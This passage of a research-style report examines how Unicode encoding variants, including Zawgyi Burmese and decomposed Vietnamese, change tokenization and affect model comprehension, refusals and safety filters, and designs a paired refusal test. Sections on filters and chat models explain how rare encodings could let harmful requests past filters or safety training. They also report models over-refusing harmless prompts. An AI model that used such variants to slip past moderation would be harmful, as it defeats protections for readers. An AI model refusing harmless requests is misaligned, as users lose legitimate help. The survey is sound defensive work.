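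Meta had also changed its approach worldwide. In January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations. Between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million, according to company figures reported by Human Rights Myanmar. The share that Meta detected on its own fell from 95 percent to between 66 and 74 percent. The study shows that enforcement can weaken for reasons unrelated to the script, but it can't show that this change left more hate speech online in Myanmar.

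The 57 percent of posts that disappeared in the first month is not comparable to the 63 percent that Facebook reported in 2018. Human Rights Myanmar's figure is the share of a chosen sample that was no longer online, for whatever reason. Facebook's figure is the share of its removals that did not begin with a user's report. Meta now publishes only global enforcement figures, so nobody outside the company can continue the 2018 series for Myanmar.

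## What tokenizers do with the variants

Facebook converted Burmese posts to Unicode before passing them to its classifiers. A language model's tokenizer may do something similar, rewriting text by fixed rules before splitting it into tokens. If those rules merge two variants, the model receives the same tokens for both, and the second step of the argument fails. Otherwise the tokens differ, and how much depends mainly on how common each variant was in the text used to build the vocabulary.

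### Where normalization takes place

SentencePiece, an open-source tokenizer library from Google, puts normalization first. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, describe four components:

1. The normalizer rewrites text so that equivalent characters have one form.
2. The trainer builds the vocabulary from the normalized text.
3. The encoder runs the same normalizer on each new input and then splits the result into tokens.
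4. The decoder turns tokens back into text.

Step 3 normalizes a user's message the same way as the training text, so decoding returns the normalized text and not the original. Someone who submits "Việt" in decomposed form would get the composed form back.

The default is NFKC, but developers can choose another setting or write their own rules. The library applies normalization as a list of replacements, using the longest listed sequence that matches. For example, one rule replaces "A", a circumflex and a grave accent with the single code point U+1EA6. Sorting combining marks is hard to express as a list of replacements, so the library covers only part of NFKC and does not fully reorder marks. As a result, a tokenizer documented as using NFKC may produce different tokens for the two orders of *asat* and the dot below in Burmese.

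Developers can also normalize their training text while collecting it. Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) ran NFKC on web text before training in *MUTANT*, a recipe for tokenizers that they applied to Indian languages. If developers do this but leave users' messages as typed, the tokenizer can receive non-standard variants that were entirely absent from its training text.

Rana and colleagues note the same need for consistency in an experiment that split words into roots and endings. The software had to process users' text the same way as the training text, which reduced its speed from 194,000 to 90,000 tokens per second. Unicode normalization should slow processing much less, since it needs neither language detection nor analysis of word structure, the two stages that caused the slowdown.

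### Counting the bytes

Many current tokenizers start from UTF-8 bytes. A code point below U+0080 takes one byte, one from U+0080 to U+07FF takes two, and one from U+0800 to U+FFFF takes three. The table shows this for four words from earlier sections.

| Word | Variant | Code points | Bytes | Bytes in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Việt | composed | 4 | 6 | 56 69 E1 BB 87 74 |
| Việt | mixed | 5 | 7 | 56 69 C3 AA CC A3 74 |
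| Việt | decomposed | 6 | 8 | 56 69 65 CC A3 CC 82 74 |
| Hindi बाढ़ ("flood") | dotted letter whole | 3 | 9 | E0 A4 AC E0 A4 BE E0 A5 9D |
| Hindi बाढ़ | letter and dot separate | 4 | 12 | E0 A4 AC E0 A4 BE E0 A4 A2 E0 A4 BC |
| Malayalam ഞാൻ ("I") | since Unicode 5.1 | 3 | 9 | E0 B4 9E E0 B4 BE E0 B5 BB |
| Malayalam ഞാൻ | older, with joiner | 5 | 15 | E0 B4 9E E0 B4 BE E0 B4 A8 E0 B5 8D E2 80 8D |
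| Burmese မြန်မာ | standard Unicode | 6 | 18 | E1 80 99 E1 80 BC E1 80 94 E1 80 BA, then six bytes for မာ |
| Burmese မြန်မာ | Zawgyi | 6 | 18 | E1 80 BB E1 80 99 E1 80 94 E1 80 B9, then the same six bytes for မာ |

NFC doesn't always make text shorter. It turns all three forms of "Việt" into the six-byte one, but it turns both forms of the Hindi word into the 12-byte one because it always splits that dotted letter. It leaves the two Malayalam forms unchanged.

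The two Burmese forms have the same length and differ in only three of their 18 bytes. Both end in E1 80 99 E1 80 AC, the six bytes for မာ. A developer who compared message lengths would find no difference, even though the strings share at most some of their tokens.

In a byte-level tokenizer, a text can't have more tokens than bytes, but it can come close to that limit if the vocabulary has no multi-byte tokens for its script. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026), which presents a tokenizer for Indian languages, compares it with Mistral's Tekken on a 37-character sentence in Odia, a language of eastern India. Shravan's tokenizer splits the sentence into 21 tokens and Tekken into 99. Tekken has no tokens from the Odia part of Unicode, so each of the 31 Odia characters becomes three tokens, one per byte, and the five spaces and the full stop account for the other six.

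That sentence also shows how a variant changes the token count at this limit. It contains the dotted letter ଡ଼ twice, and the count of 37 characters is right only if each one is stored as a letter and a separate dot. If each were stored as the single code point U+0B5C, the sentence would have 35 characters and Tekken would need about 93 tokens. NFC always produces the longer form because this letter, like its Hindi counterpart, is a composition exclusion.

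### What the rare variant loses

The gap can be larger once the tokenizer has learned whole words in one variant. Suppose the developers' sample contains the composed form of "Việt" 10,000 times and the decomposed form 300 times, and the vocabulary fills up when the most frequent remaining pair occurs 500 times.

The composed word can become a single token, since every join it needs occurs at least 10,000 times. In the decomposed word, the algorithm may join the two bytes of the dot below, because other decomposed words also contain them. But the last joins occur only in this word, so they have a count of 300 and never enter the vocabulary. The model then receives one token for the composed word and several for the decomposed one. If the developers had normalized the sample, all 10,300 occurrences would have counted towards the same token.

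The variants may still share some tokens. Both Burmese forms of မြန်မာ end in U+1019 U+102C, so a token for that pair could occur in either. But Zawgyi text does not contain the sequence *ma* followed by the medial *r*, which is common in standard Unicode text.

Zawgyi text can also match tokens that belong to other words. In standard Unicode, U+1000 U+103B is ကျ (*kya*), an ordinary way to begin a syllable. Zawgyi uses U+103B for a medial *r* and stores it before its letter, so the same two code points may be the last letter of one word and the first sign of the next. Since no space separates the words, a tokenizer with a token for ကျ could merge parts of both into one token.

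The potential loss varies by model. Rana and colleagues measured the fertility of several tokenizers, which is the number of tokens each needs per word. The table gives some of their results.

| Tokenizer | Type | English | Hindi | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (Google) | SentencePiece | 1.39 | 1.47 | 3.45 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | variant of OpenAI's tiktoken | 1.33 | 1.72 | 3.51 |
| Llama-4 (Meta) | byte-pair encoding | 1.34 | 1.83 | 4.95 |
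| Mistral-Nemo | Tekken | 1.41 | 2.05 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | byte-pair encoding | 1.34 | 3.02 | 7.95 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | byte-level byte-pair encoding | 1.41 | 4.86 | 12.77 |

Gemma-3 averages fewer than 1.5 tokens per Hindi word, so many common words must be single tokens. A rare variant of such a word could take several. Qwen3 already splits most Hindi words into small pieces, so a variant would break up fewer long tokens. The tokenizers that encode the usual form in the fewest tokens may therefore show the widest gap between variants, unless they normalize.

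### Finding out whether a model normalizes

A tokenizer's type does not determine whether it normalizes text. Gemma-3 uses SentencePiece, which applies NFKC by default, but the model's developers could have changed that setting. A byte-level tokenizer can process any sequence of bytes, so it doesn't need normalization, but developers can still apply NFC first. Rana and colleagues list the vocabulary size, training method and training data of nine tokenizers, including all those in the table above, but do not list normalization.

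The setting is part of the tokenizer that a developer publishes, so anyone can test it by encoding a few strings and decoding them again. If the tokenizer can represent every character, the code points that come back show which form it applied:

| Input | No normalization | NFC | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| decomposed ệ: U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | unchanged | U+1EC7 | U+1EC7 |
| Hindi letter U+095D | unchanged | U+0922 U+093C | U+0922 U+093C |
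| Roman numeral Ⅳ: U+2163 | unchanged | unchanged | "IV" |

A result that fits none of these columns would point to custom rules or to a partial version like SentencePiece's.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), a study of what tokenizers cost speakers of African languages, lists the tokenizers of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open releases as inspectable, though users must request access to the Llama and Gemma files. Anthropic and Google let outsiders count tokens for Claude and Gemini but not see the tokens themselves. If the composed and decomposed forms of a word have different counts, nothing merged them before the count. Equal counts are inconclusive, because different sequences of tokens can have the same length, so a tester would need to try many words.

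Shravan ran a decoding test of this kind for a different purpose, encoding and decoding 1,000 sentences in 11 Indian languages. All 1,000 matched the input byte for byte. Shravan's tokenizer is based on OpenAI's o200k_base and uses the same decoder and the same step for splitting text before byte-pair encoding. The result is what one would expect if neither tokenizer normalizes, but it isn't proof, because a sentence already in normalized form would match even if the tokenizer did normalize.

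Shravan also found that the tokenizer did not remove or flag two invisible control characters, the zero-width space (U+200B) and a character that reverses text direction (U+202E). According to Shravan, none of the other byte-level tokenizers tested did either. NFC and NFKC would not remove these characters, or the joiner in older Malayalam text.

A tokenizer with a closed vocabulary and no byte fallback replaces any character missing from its vocabulary with a symbol for unknown text. If the vocabulary lacked the zero-width joiner, the older form of ഞാൻ would reach the model with an unknown symbol at the end. A byte-level tokenizer would keep the joiner as three bytes, which it may or may not have learned to merge.

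### When other software runs the tokenizer

People often run a published model in inference software that its developers did not write, and that software may have its own implementation of the tokenizer. SentencePiece stores its normalization rules in the same file as the vocabulary so that the file alone determines the result. Software applies these rules if it loads the file through the SentencePiece library. If it copies only the vocabulary, it would leave them out, and the model would then receive variants that its developers had intended to merge.

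Converting tokenizers between formats is routine. Shravan's tokenizer began as an OpenAI file for the tiktoken library. Converting it to the format of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, changed how the file lists its merges. The new list has 301,398 entries for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens because it includes several ways to build the same token. A setting tells the software to use a whole token where one exists, so the output stays the same. Someone who copied the list without that setting could get different tokens.

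The same could happen to a normalization setting, and tests in English would not reveal it. The direct check is to run the three strings in the table above through both the developer's tokenizer and the inference software and compare the tokens.

### Measurements on Indian languages

Brahma, Karthika and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages*, measured how much consistent spelling saves in tokenization. They trained tokenizers for 17 languages on two versions of a text collection, the original and one in which they had replaced the dot for a nasal sound with the matching consonant, so that the Hindi अंदर ("inside") became अन्दर, for example. They used byte-pair encoding and Unigram, a method that starts with a large list of possible tokens and prunes it. They tested the tokenizers on 997 sentences in each language.

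| Vocabulary size | Byte-pair, original | Byte-pair, normalized | Unigram, original | Unigram, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 2.190 | 2.137 | 2.148 | 2.093 |
| 64,000 | 1.926 | 1.872 | 1.895 | 1.838 |
| 128,000 | 1.717 | 1.664 | 1.695 | 1.663 |
| 256,000 | 1.568 | 1.517 | 1.575 | 1.530 |

The average number of tokens per word fell in all eight comparisons, by about 2 to 3 percent, and all the reductions were statistically significant. The rule affected 4.36 percent of the words in the test sentences and up to 6 percent of the distinct words.

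The replacement makes words longer, since अंदर has four code points and अन्दर has five. The tokenizer still needs fewer tokens because its vocabulary no longer stores two versions of the same word. If the whole gain for byte-pair encoding with a 128,000-token vocabulary had come from the changed words, each would have to save about 1.2 tokens. Some of the gain probably came from other words, which could use the vocabulary entries freed by removing the duplicates.

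Since अंदर and अन्दर are spelling variants, the result shows how much duplicate forms can hurt a tokenizer but doesn't measure the effect of encoding variants. Brahma and colleagues also ran their text through a library that standardizes Unicode characters. If the original version skipped that step, part of the gain could come from merging encoding variants, but the 4.36 percent refers only to the spelling rule.

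Rana and colleagues tested the Unicode forms themselves. They reported tokens per word for their tokenizer under NFC, NFD and NFKC in 22 Indian languages, English and program code:

| Language | NFC | NFD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.2250 | 1.2252 | 1.2239 |
| Bengali | 1.7449 | 1.7454 | 1.7430 |
| Malayalam | 2.3025 | 2.3019 | 2.2991 |
| Kannada | 2.1845 | 2.1905 | 2.1812 |
| Manipuri | 2.2421 | 2.2487 | 2.2327 |

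The three results differ by no more than 1 percent in any of the languages. NFKC was chosen to standardize visually identical characters, but it does so for only some pairs. It does not merge the two forms of Hindi आ, for example.

The Bengali results suggest that Rana and colleagues did not build the vocabulary from text in one form and test it on the other, so the near-identical results may not show that the choice of form hardly matters. NFD splits the vowel sign for *o*, which occurs in everyday words such as ভালো ("good"), into two code points, while NFC keeps it whole. With mismatched forms, many words should have needed at least one more token, but the difference in Bengali is 0.0005 tokens per word.

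More likely, the vocabulary and the test text were in the same form each time, or the tokenizer normalized its input first. Either way, the table shows that a tokenizer can work equally well with any of the three forms if everyone uses the same one consistently, as Gorman and Pinter advise. The table does not show what happens when a user's text is in a form that was missing from the tokenizer's training text.

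### Amharic, Arabic and Yoruba

Somide's study covers 20 African languages and 11 tokenizers. It converts all text to NFC before counting, which makes the comparison between languages fair but removes the differences between composed and decomposed text. Its counts therefore do not apply directly when someone types decomposed text into a service that doesn't normalize it.

The method also includes a comparison of NFC and NFD for Arabic script and Ge'ez, the script of Amharic. Somide includes it because some tokenizers may have learned from text in inconsistent forms, "potentially doubling the token count" for scripts with many marks, though this is a conjecture rather than a measured result.

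The scripts make a doubling unlikely. In Ge'ez, each syllable is a single code point that Unicode doesn't split, so ordinary Amharic text is identical in NFC and NFD. A few Arabic letters do split, such as أ (U+0623), which becomes an alef and a combining hamza and grows from two bytes to four, but most stay the same. Yoruba, also in the study, is a better test because it uses the Latin alphabet with tone accents and dots below many vowels.

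The choice of tokenizer changes token counts much more than normalization does in any of the measurements. Amharic takes 3.04 tokens per word with Gemma 4 and 11.92 with cl100k_base, an older OpenAI tokenizer, on the same NFC text. But across 15 African languages, Somide found no significant link between extra tokens and GPT-4o's accuracy.

### Burmese

None of these four studies includes Burmese, so none compares token counts for Zawgyi and standard Unicode. Researchers could easily make the comparison with any tokenizer that outsiders can run, by converting real Zawgyi posts with the ICU rules and counting the tokens in both versions. Starting from Unicode text would be less realistic, because a converter would produce only one of the several Zawgyi sequences that people type for the same word.

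If a tokenizer has learned almost nothing of the Burmese script, the Unicode and Zawgyi versions should both take about three tokens per character. If it has learned words from Unicode text only, Zawgyi should take more tokens. If its sample contained a lot of Zawgyi, perhaps from older web pages, the gap could be small, or Zawgyi could take fewer tokens. Zawgyi would still have a disadvantage, because it can encode the same word in several ways, which splits the word's count. The three Zawgyi sequences for မြို့ ("town") in the earlier table each have five code points and 15 bytes, like the Unicode form, but the algorithm would count them as three different strings.

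Researchers would also have to compare the tokens themselves. Two versions of a text can have the same token count but different tokens, just as the two forms of မြန်မာ have the same length but different bytes.

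## Whether language models and safety filters treat the variants alike

A language model that has learned from both forms of a word may respond to them the same way even if their tokens differ, as it does with "colour" and "color". None of the studies below tests a system on the same harmful request in both variants, but they provide related evidence on how well models handle altered text and how far safety training carries over to less familiar input.

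### Possible outcomes for a harmful text

If someone uses the rarer of two variants to ask a chatbot for help with a crime, the model may understand and refuse, understand and answer, or fail to understand. A filter that screens social network posts can go wrong in the same ways, but the consequences differ.

| What the system does with the text | Chat model | Filter for posts between people |
|---|---|---|
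| recognizes the harm and refuses or blocks | protection works | protection works |
| understands the words but lets them through | the user gets harmful help | the threat reaches its readers |
| does not understand the words | the user gets a useless answer | the threat reaches its readers |

Incomprehension limits the harm only in a chat model, where the same program has to read the request and write the answer.

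Systems can also wrongly block harmless text. A model may refuse a question it can't interpret, and a filter may flag an innocent word as an insult. A test that contains only harmful text can't detect these errors, so a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

### How much Zawgyi is in the training text

Developers collect much of their Burmese training text from the web, and most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi until at least 2019. According to *Myanmar XNLI*, some Burmese content online is still not in Unicode and may therefore be present in raw datasets, but the paper does not estimate how much. Two of the models it tests, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, were trained on CC-100, a collection of web text in 100 languages. The paper does not cover how the compilers of CC-100 treated Zawgyi.

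Compilers have three main options:

- If they convert Zawgyi to Unicode, the model gets more Burmese text but never sees Zawgyi.
- If they discard it, the model never sees Zawgyi and has less Burmese to learn from.
- If they keep it, with or without a label, the model learns from both encodings but gets less text in each.

Converting Zawgyi training text to Unicode is probably best for a model's Burmese overall, but it makes Zawgyi messages unfamiliar to the model unless the service also converts what its users type.

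A corpus with many pages from before Myanmar's switch to Unicode could contain more Zawgyi than Unicode, so Zawgyi may not be the rarer variant for every model. Running a Zawgyi detector over the Burmese portion of a public corpus would show which is more common, provided the detector doesn't mistake Shan or Mon for Zawgyi.

The most dangerous combination would be a base model trained on plenty of Zawgyi and safety training that contains none, because the model could then understand a Zawgyi request without having learned to refuse it. This is plausible because developers often create training examples in smaller languages with translation software, which normally produces standard Unicode. *Myanmar XNLI*, for instance, used Google's translation service to turn 392,702 English sentence pairs into Burmese.

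A model can learn a skill from examples in one language and apply it in another, though. In one experiment from the same paper, mDeBERTa learned from English examples alone to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It then judged 75.7 percent of Burmese pairs correctly, compared with 87.2 percent of English pairs. Guessing would give about 33 percent. Refusals may likewise carry over from Unicode to Zawgyi. Researchers could first convert the 5,000 Burmese test pairs to Zawgyi and repeat the test to see how well a model understands Zawgyi.

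### What altered characters do to accuracy

The Hindi parser that Gorman and Pinter tested gained only 0.29 points from normalization, but it was trained on a mixture of both spellings. Inconsistent spelling could harm performance less in a language model trained on far more text in both spellings. It could do more harm in a model whose developers normalized the training text but not users' messages, because the other spelling would appear only in those messages.

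Preprocessing can also remove characters that a language needs. Gorman and Pinter cite a 2024 study by Kirov and colleagues of how models convert South Asian languages between scripts. The study found that the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, lacked the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. A filter built on mT5 could not represent these characters, no matter how many examples its developers added later.

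The most controlled evidence on altered characters comes from *TokSuite*, for which Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 language models with the same design, starting values and training data but different tokenizers. Any difference in results therefore comes from the tokenizer. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting token embeddings.

The researchers then wrote 40 easy questions, such as one about the capital of France, and most of the models answered them correctly. Native speakers translated the questions into Chinese, Italian, Persian and Turkish, and altered them in ways that change the tokens but not the meaning. The score for each alteration is the share of its original accuracy that the model loses. With a score of 0.53, accuracy of 80 percent would fall to about 38 percent.

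The table shows the loss for some of the tokenizers, which are named after their models. "Styled letters" are Unicode characters such as circled letters. "Changed marks" include optional vowel signs in Persian and wrong accents in Italian. "Noise" covers typing errors, look-alike letters and spacing errors.

| Tokenizer | Styled letters, English | Changed marks, other languages | Noise, English |
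|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

Altıntaş and colleagues attribute XGLM's small loss on styled letters to its use of NFKC, which turns most of these characters into ordinary letters before the model receives them. XGLM has no such advantage when accents are added or removed, because NFKC does not undo those changes.

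ByT5 processes single bytes, which avoids unfamiliar tokens, but it still lost about half its accuracy on styled letters. This result also matters for scripts whose letters tokenizers often split into bytes. Gorman and Pinter likewise argue that inconsistent encoding can still affect models that process bytes or characters.

A larger model may not solve the problem. With the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the average loss across all alterations was 0.26 for the models with 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 for the seven-billion-parameter model. Commercial-scale models with far more training did only modestly better.

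We can't infer from these results how large the losses would be for Vietnamese or Hindi variants. Styled letters are linked to ordinary ones only by compatibility equivalence, and they are probably much rarer in training text than decomposed Vietnamese. The test doesn't cover Burmese, Vietnamese or any Indian language. It also measures recall of facts, such as the capital of France, in base models without safety training, so it doesn't show whether a model would still refuse a harmful request.

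### What the safety studies tested

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested ten chat models on 500 prompts that native speakers translated from English into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Urdu. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and its labels matched those of human annotators reasonably well on a sample. For a given model, only 12.8 percent of prompts received the same label in all the languages.

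Models generally gave safe answers more often in Hindi and Marathi than in languages with less training text, such as Odia and Punjabi. This supports the idea that safety training transfers unevenly to less familiar input. But translation changes the words, the grammar and often the script, while an encoding variant changes only the code points, so the gap between two variants of Hindi could be far smaller than the gap between Hindi and Odia.

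The study also found evidence of the opposite error. Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models, refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A developer who tested only harmful prompts might mistake a high refusal rate for strong protection.

However, the labels do not fully separate the three outcomes. An appropriate refusal can count as "safe" as well as a "refusal", and "ambiguous" covers both nonsensical and evasive answers. Qwen 1.5 gave ambiguous answers to 53.8 percent of the Odia prompts, probably in some cases because it did not understand them.

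To check whether tokenizers could represent their prompts, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 of them through the tokenizers of two other models, IndicBERT and XLM-R, and found no unknown tokens. Missing characters are therefore unlikely to have caused the differences between languages. The check is weak evidence about variants, because a tokenizer can split a rare variant into many familiar pieces without producing an unknown token.

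The closest study of filters is *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe in English and ten Indian languages. The model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed harmful texts and false alarms, averaged 0.88 on prompts. It was 0.891 for English and averaged 0.879 for the other languages.

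Most of the messages in both training and testing came from Google Translate, so their code points are probably more uniform than those in text people type on different keyboards. The small gap between English and the other languages shows how the filter handles this translated text, but not what happens when a Hindi speaker's keyboard produces the other form of a dotted letter.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that the filter wrongly blocked none of the safe prompts in XSTest, which mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with truly unsafe ones. This result is doubtful because their percentages match a test of 450 prompts in which only one counted as safe. Catching 263 of 449 unsafe prompts gives 58.57 percent, and labelling 264 of all 450 prompts correctly gives 58.67 percent. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, so most of them seem to have been mislabelled or left out. The zero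 false alarms are therefore weak evidence that the filter spares harmless text, even in the usual encoding.

Two studies cover harmful text in Burmese. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2022), Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues collected Facebook posts from October 2018 to June 2020, a period that includes the national switch to Unicode. Burmese speakers labelled 5,646 posts and found hate speech in 225. The researchers converted Zawgyi text to Unicode before training their classifiers. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.92.

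That score applies only to text after conversion. The researchers also removed posts of fewer than three syllables, which are often the hardest to identify as Zawgyi or Unicode. They found the posts by searching for 158 hateful terms, and this search may have missed posts in the other encoding. The dataset therefore can't show how common Zawgyi was on Facebook or how a classifier would handle unconverted posts.

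Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026) built *BURMESE-SAN*, a benchmark of 3,920 Burmese examples for language models, including 400 that test hate speech recognition. For a separate sentiment task, they normalized the text and corrected typing errors and misplaced characters. They kept distorted spellings in the hate speech examples because people use them on social media, sometimes to avoid detection. This makes the hate speech task more realistic, but without a corrected copy of each post, the benchmark cannot measure how much the distortions lower the score. None of the tasks compares Zawgyi with Unicode.

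Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026) ran the closest test for Vietnamese in *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* They tested four models that choose from a list of labels instead of writing an answer, on tasks that included hate speech detection. They altered the text in three ways: using abbreviations common in online chat, adding typing errors, and removing all accents and other marks. Scores are in macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight, on a scale of 0 to 100. The strongest model, JEV, had the following average scores across 12 tests.

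| Text | JEV's average score |
|---|---|
| original | 69.44 |
| chat abbreviations | 68.34 |
| typing errors | 66.37 |
| no accents or marks | 59.93 |

Across the four models, removing the marks lowered the average score by between 9.51 and 15.47 points. These losses are not an estimate for decomposed text, because removing marks makes different words identical, while decomposing them keeps all the information and looks the same to a reader. Removing the marks changed 98 percent of the texts, so converting the originals to NFD would probably change nearly as many. Ha and colleagues could test the models on NFD text with very little extra work.

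In a hate speech test from the same study, GLiNER, another of the four models, labelled 6,678 of 6,680 comments as hate, and about nine in ten of those labels were wrong. Such a model would probably treat composed and decomposed comments alike, but it would be useless as a filter.

None of these five safety studies compares the same text in two encodings or normalization forms in its main experiments. Other researchers may have run such a test, and companies may have unpublished results.

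### When the filter and the model normalize differently

The tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared do not all normalize text the same way, so a filter and a chat model from different developers may receive different tokens for the same message. For example, someone might send a harmful request in decomposed Vietnamese when both systems have learned mainly from composed text.

| Filter normalizes | Chat model normalizes | Likely result |
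|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both receive the usual tokens, so the variant makes no difference |
| yes | no | the filter works as usual; the model may understand or refuse less well |
| no | yes | the filter may miss the request; the model understands it fully |
| no | no | both may handle the request less well |

A service that relies on its filter is most exposed when only the chat model normalizes text. The filter then receives unfamiliar tokens, but the model receives an ordinary request and can answer it in full. The model should still refuse as it normally does, because it receives the same tokens as for composed text. The added risk is therefore limited to requests that the filter would have caught in composed form and the model would not have refused.

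A filter that checks the answer could still catch some of these, because a chat model is likely to answer in the composed form that dominates its training text, which the filter handles well. The check is less reliable for Burmese if the model answers Zawgyi prompts in Zawgyi.

The same problem arises for Zawgyi, with conversion instead of normalization. If only the filter converts the text, misdetecting the encoding can also cause a false alarm, because the filter receives garbled text while the chat model receives the original.

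A mismatch is less likely when the filter and the chat model come from the same family. IndicGuard, for example, inherits Gemma's tokenizer, since Bramhecha and colleagues changed only the model's behaviour. But the filter and the chat model can still differ if other software rewrites the text before one receives it, or if their safety examples contain different variants.

People can also alter characters to get harmful text past a filter, and a system that handles ordinary variants badly may be more vulnerable to this.

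### How a paired test would work

The missing measurement is simple to design. Researchers would write harmful prompts in Burmese, encode each in both Unicode and Zawgyi, and send both versions to the same model with the same settings.

| | Refused in Zawgyi | Not refused in Zawgyi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in Unicode | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Not refused in Unicode | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

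The model refused 90 percent of the 200 prompts in Unicode and 78 percent in Zawgyi. It refused 150 prompts in both encodings and 14 in neither, so only the other 36 show a difference between the encodings. It refused 30 of these only in Unicode and 6 only in Zawgyi, a difference of 24 prompts, which accounts for the 12-point gap.

If the encoding made no difference, each of these 36 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would then occur about 7 times in 100,000. This calculation, McNemar's test, requires the number of prompts that changed in each direction, not just the totals. Refusal rates of 90 and 78 percent could also come from 44 prompts refused only in Unicode and 20 refused only in Zawgyi, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

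Chatbots often answer the same prompt differently, so some results would change even if the encoding stayed the same. Researchers should therefore send the Unicode version twice and count how often the result changes. If about 6 refusals disappeared and 6 others appeared between the two runs, ordinary variation would account for the 6 prompts refused only in Zawgyi, but most of the 30 would still need an explanation.

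The refusal rates don't show whether the Zawgyi answers are dangerous. Reviewers would have to read the answers to the prompts that the model did not refuse. Suppose 18 of the 20 such answers in Unicode contain usable harmful help. The result for Zawgyi could go either way:

- If 8 of the 44 answers are usable and the rest are nonsense, Zawgyi produces harmful help for 4 percent of the prompts, compared with 9 percent for Unicode. The model refuses less often in Zawgyi but also does less harm.
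- If 40 of the 44 are usable, the figure for Zawgyi is 20 percent, and the safety gap is real.

When a model replies that it can't read a message, that is a failure to understand, though a quick reviewer or an automatic judge may count it as a refusal. Researchers should convert Zawgyi answers to Unicode before judging them, because the judge may also have trouble reading Zawgyi.

Comprehension needs to be measured separately, using harmless questions with known answers. If the model answers 85 percent correctly in Unicode and 80 percent in Zawgyi, it clearly understands both. If it answers only 10 percent correctly in Zawgyi, most of the Zawgyi requests it did not refuse probably got no useful answer. The same questions also show how often the model refuses harmless requests in each encoding.

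The Zawgyi prompts should include text that people typed themselves, not only converted text. Researchers should also test both the public app and the developers' interface, because the app may convert messages before the model receives them.

For a filter, the researchers would count flagged posts instead of refusals and include harmless posts in both encodings. The 30 threats flagged only in Unicode would all reach readers when typed in Zawgyi, whether or not the filter could process the text. Measuring comprehension would still help explain why the filter missed them. If it also fails on harmless Zawgyi text, it can't process the encoding. If it sorts harmless Zawgyi text correctly by topic but misses the threats, its training data probably included too few harmful examples in Zawgyi.

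## What normalization, conversion and training on variants can fix

No single remedy covers every variant. Normalization needs only Unicode's character data, but other remedies depend on knowing the language, recognizing a legacy encoding or having enough training examples. The table shows the simplest remedy for each type of variant.

| Variant | Simplest remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| composed and decomposed Vietnamese; Hindi dotted letters | any of the four normalization forms | loss of the exact sequence the writer typed |
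| circled letters, superscripts | NFKC or NFKD | 10² becomes 102 |
| Hindi आ typed as two code points; Arabic and Persian yeh | rules for the script or language | wrong changes if the software misidentifies the language |
| Zawgyi | detection, then conversion | damage to Unicode text that the detector mistakes for Zawgyi |
| variants that no rule covers | training on examples | data in every variant |

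### Consistent standard normalization

Gorman and Pinter want developers to apply one normalization form everywhere, and they think any of the four will do. They recommend this partly because the algorithm is fast, always gives the same result, and comes with nearly every modern programming language. If developers apply it to the training text, users' messages and lists of forbidden words, it merges every canonical variant without needing to identify the language.

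Normalization can lose information, and the four forms differ in how much they lose. NFC and NFD preserve the appearance of the text, but NFKC and NFKD turn 10² into 102, which is a different number. Altıntaş and colleagues found that NFKC protected the model with XGLM's tokenizer from styled letters, but they also note that this tokenizer can't faithfully represent or generate such characters. The model therefore could not write a formula with superscripts.

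Normalization, even to NFC, can also remove information the model needs. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot why her software can't find a file called "Việt.txt". The name on the disk is decomposed and the name in her code is composed. She pastes both into the chat, but if the tokenizer normalizes its input, the model receives the same name twice and can't identify the cause.

Neither objection matters much for a filter, which outputs a label and never has to return the text. The problem doesn't arise in Gorman and Pinter's experiment with a Hindi parser either, because a parser only analyses sentences. For a chat model, NFKC is hard to justify. NFC is a reasonable default for conversation, but a service for programmers needs access to the original code points.

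Adding normalization to a trained model can also make things worse. NFC splits the Hindi letter U+095D into two code points. If the model's training text mostly contained the single code point, normalizing users' messages would replace a familiar form with a rare one. Developers should count both forms in the training text before adding normalization.

Changing the tokenizer itself takes more work. Gorman and Pinter write that it isn't obvious how to modify the tokenizer and vocabulary of a trained model, so users depend on the original developers' choices. Rana and colleagues did replace the tokenizer of a Llama model with one billion parameters. They gave each new token missing from the old vocabulary the average of the learned vectors for the old tokens that spelled it, then retrained only the input and output layers on 40 billion tokens.

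The model's average score stayed at 0.34 on English tests and fell from 0.58 to 0.57 on tests in Indian languages. These tests did not measure refusals, so anyone who did this to a chatbot would have to retest its safety training.

Normalization does nothing for the two forms of Hindi आ or for Zawgyi, because Unicode declares no equivalence in either case.

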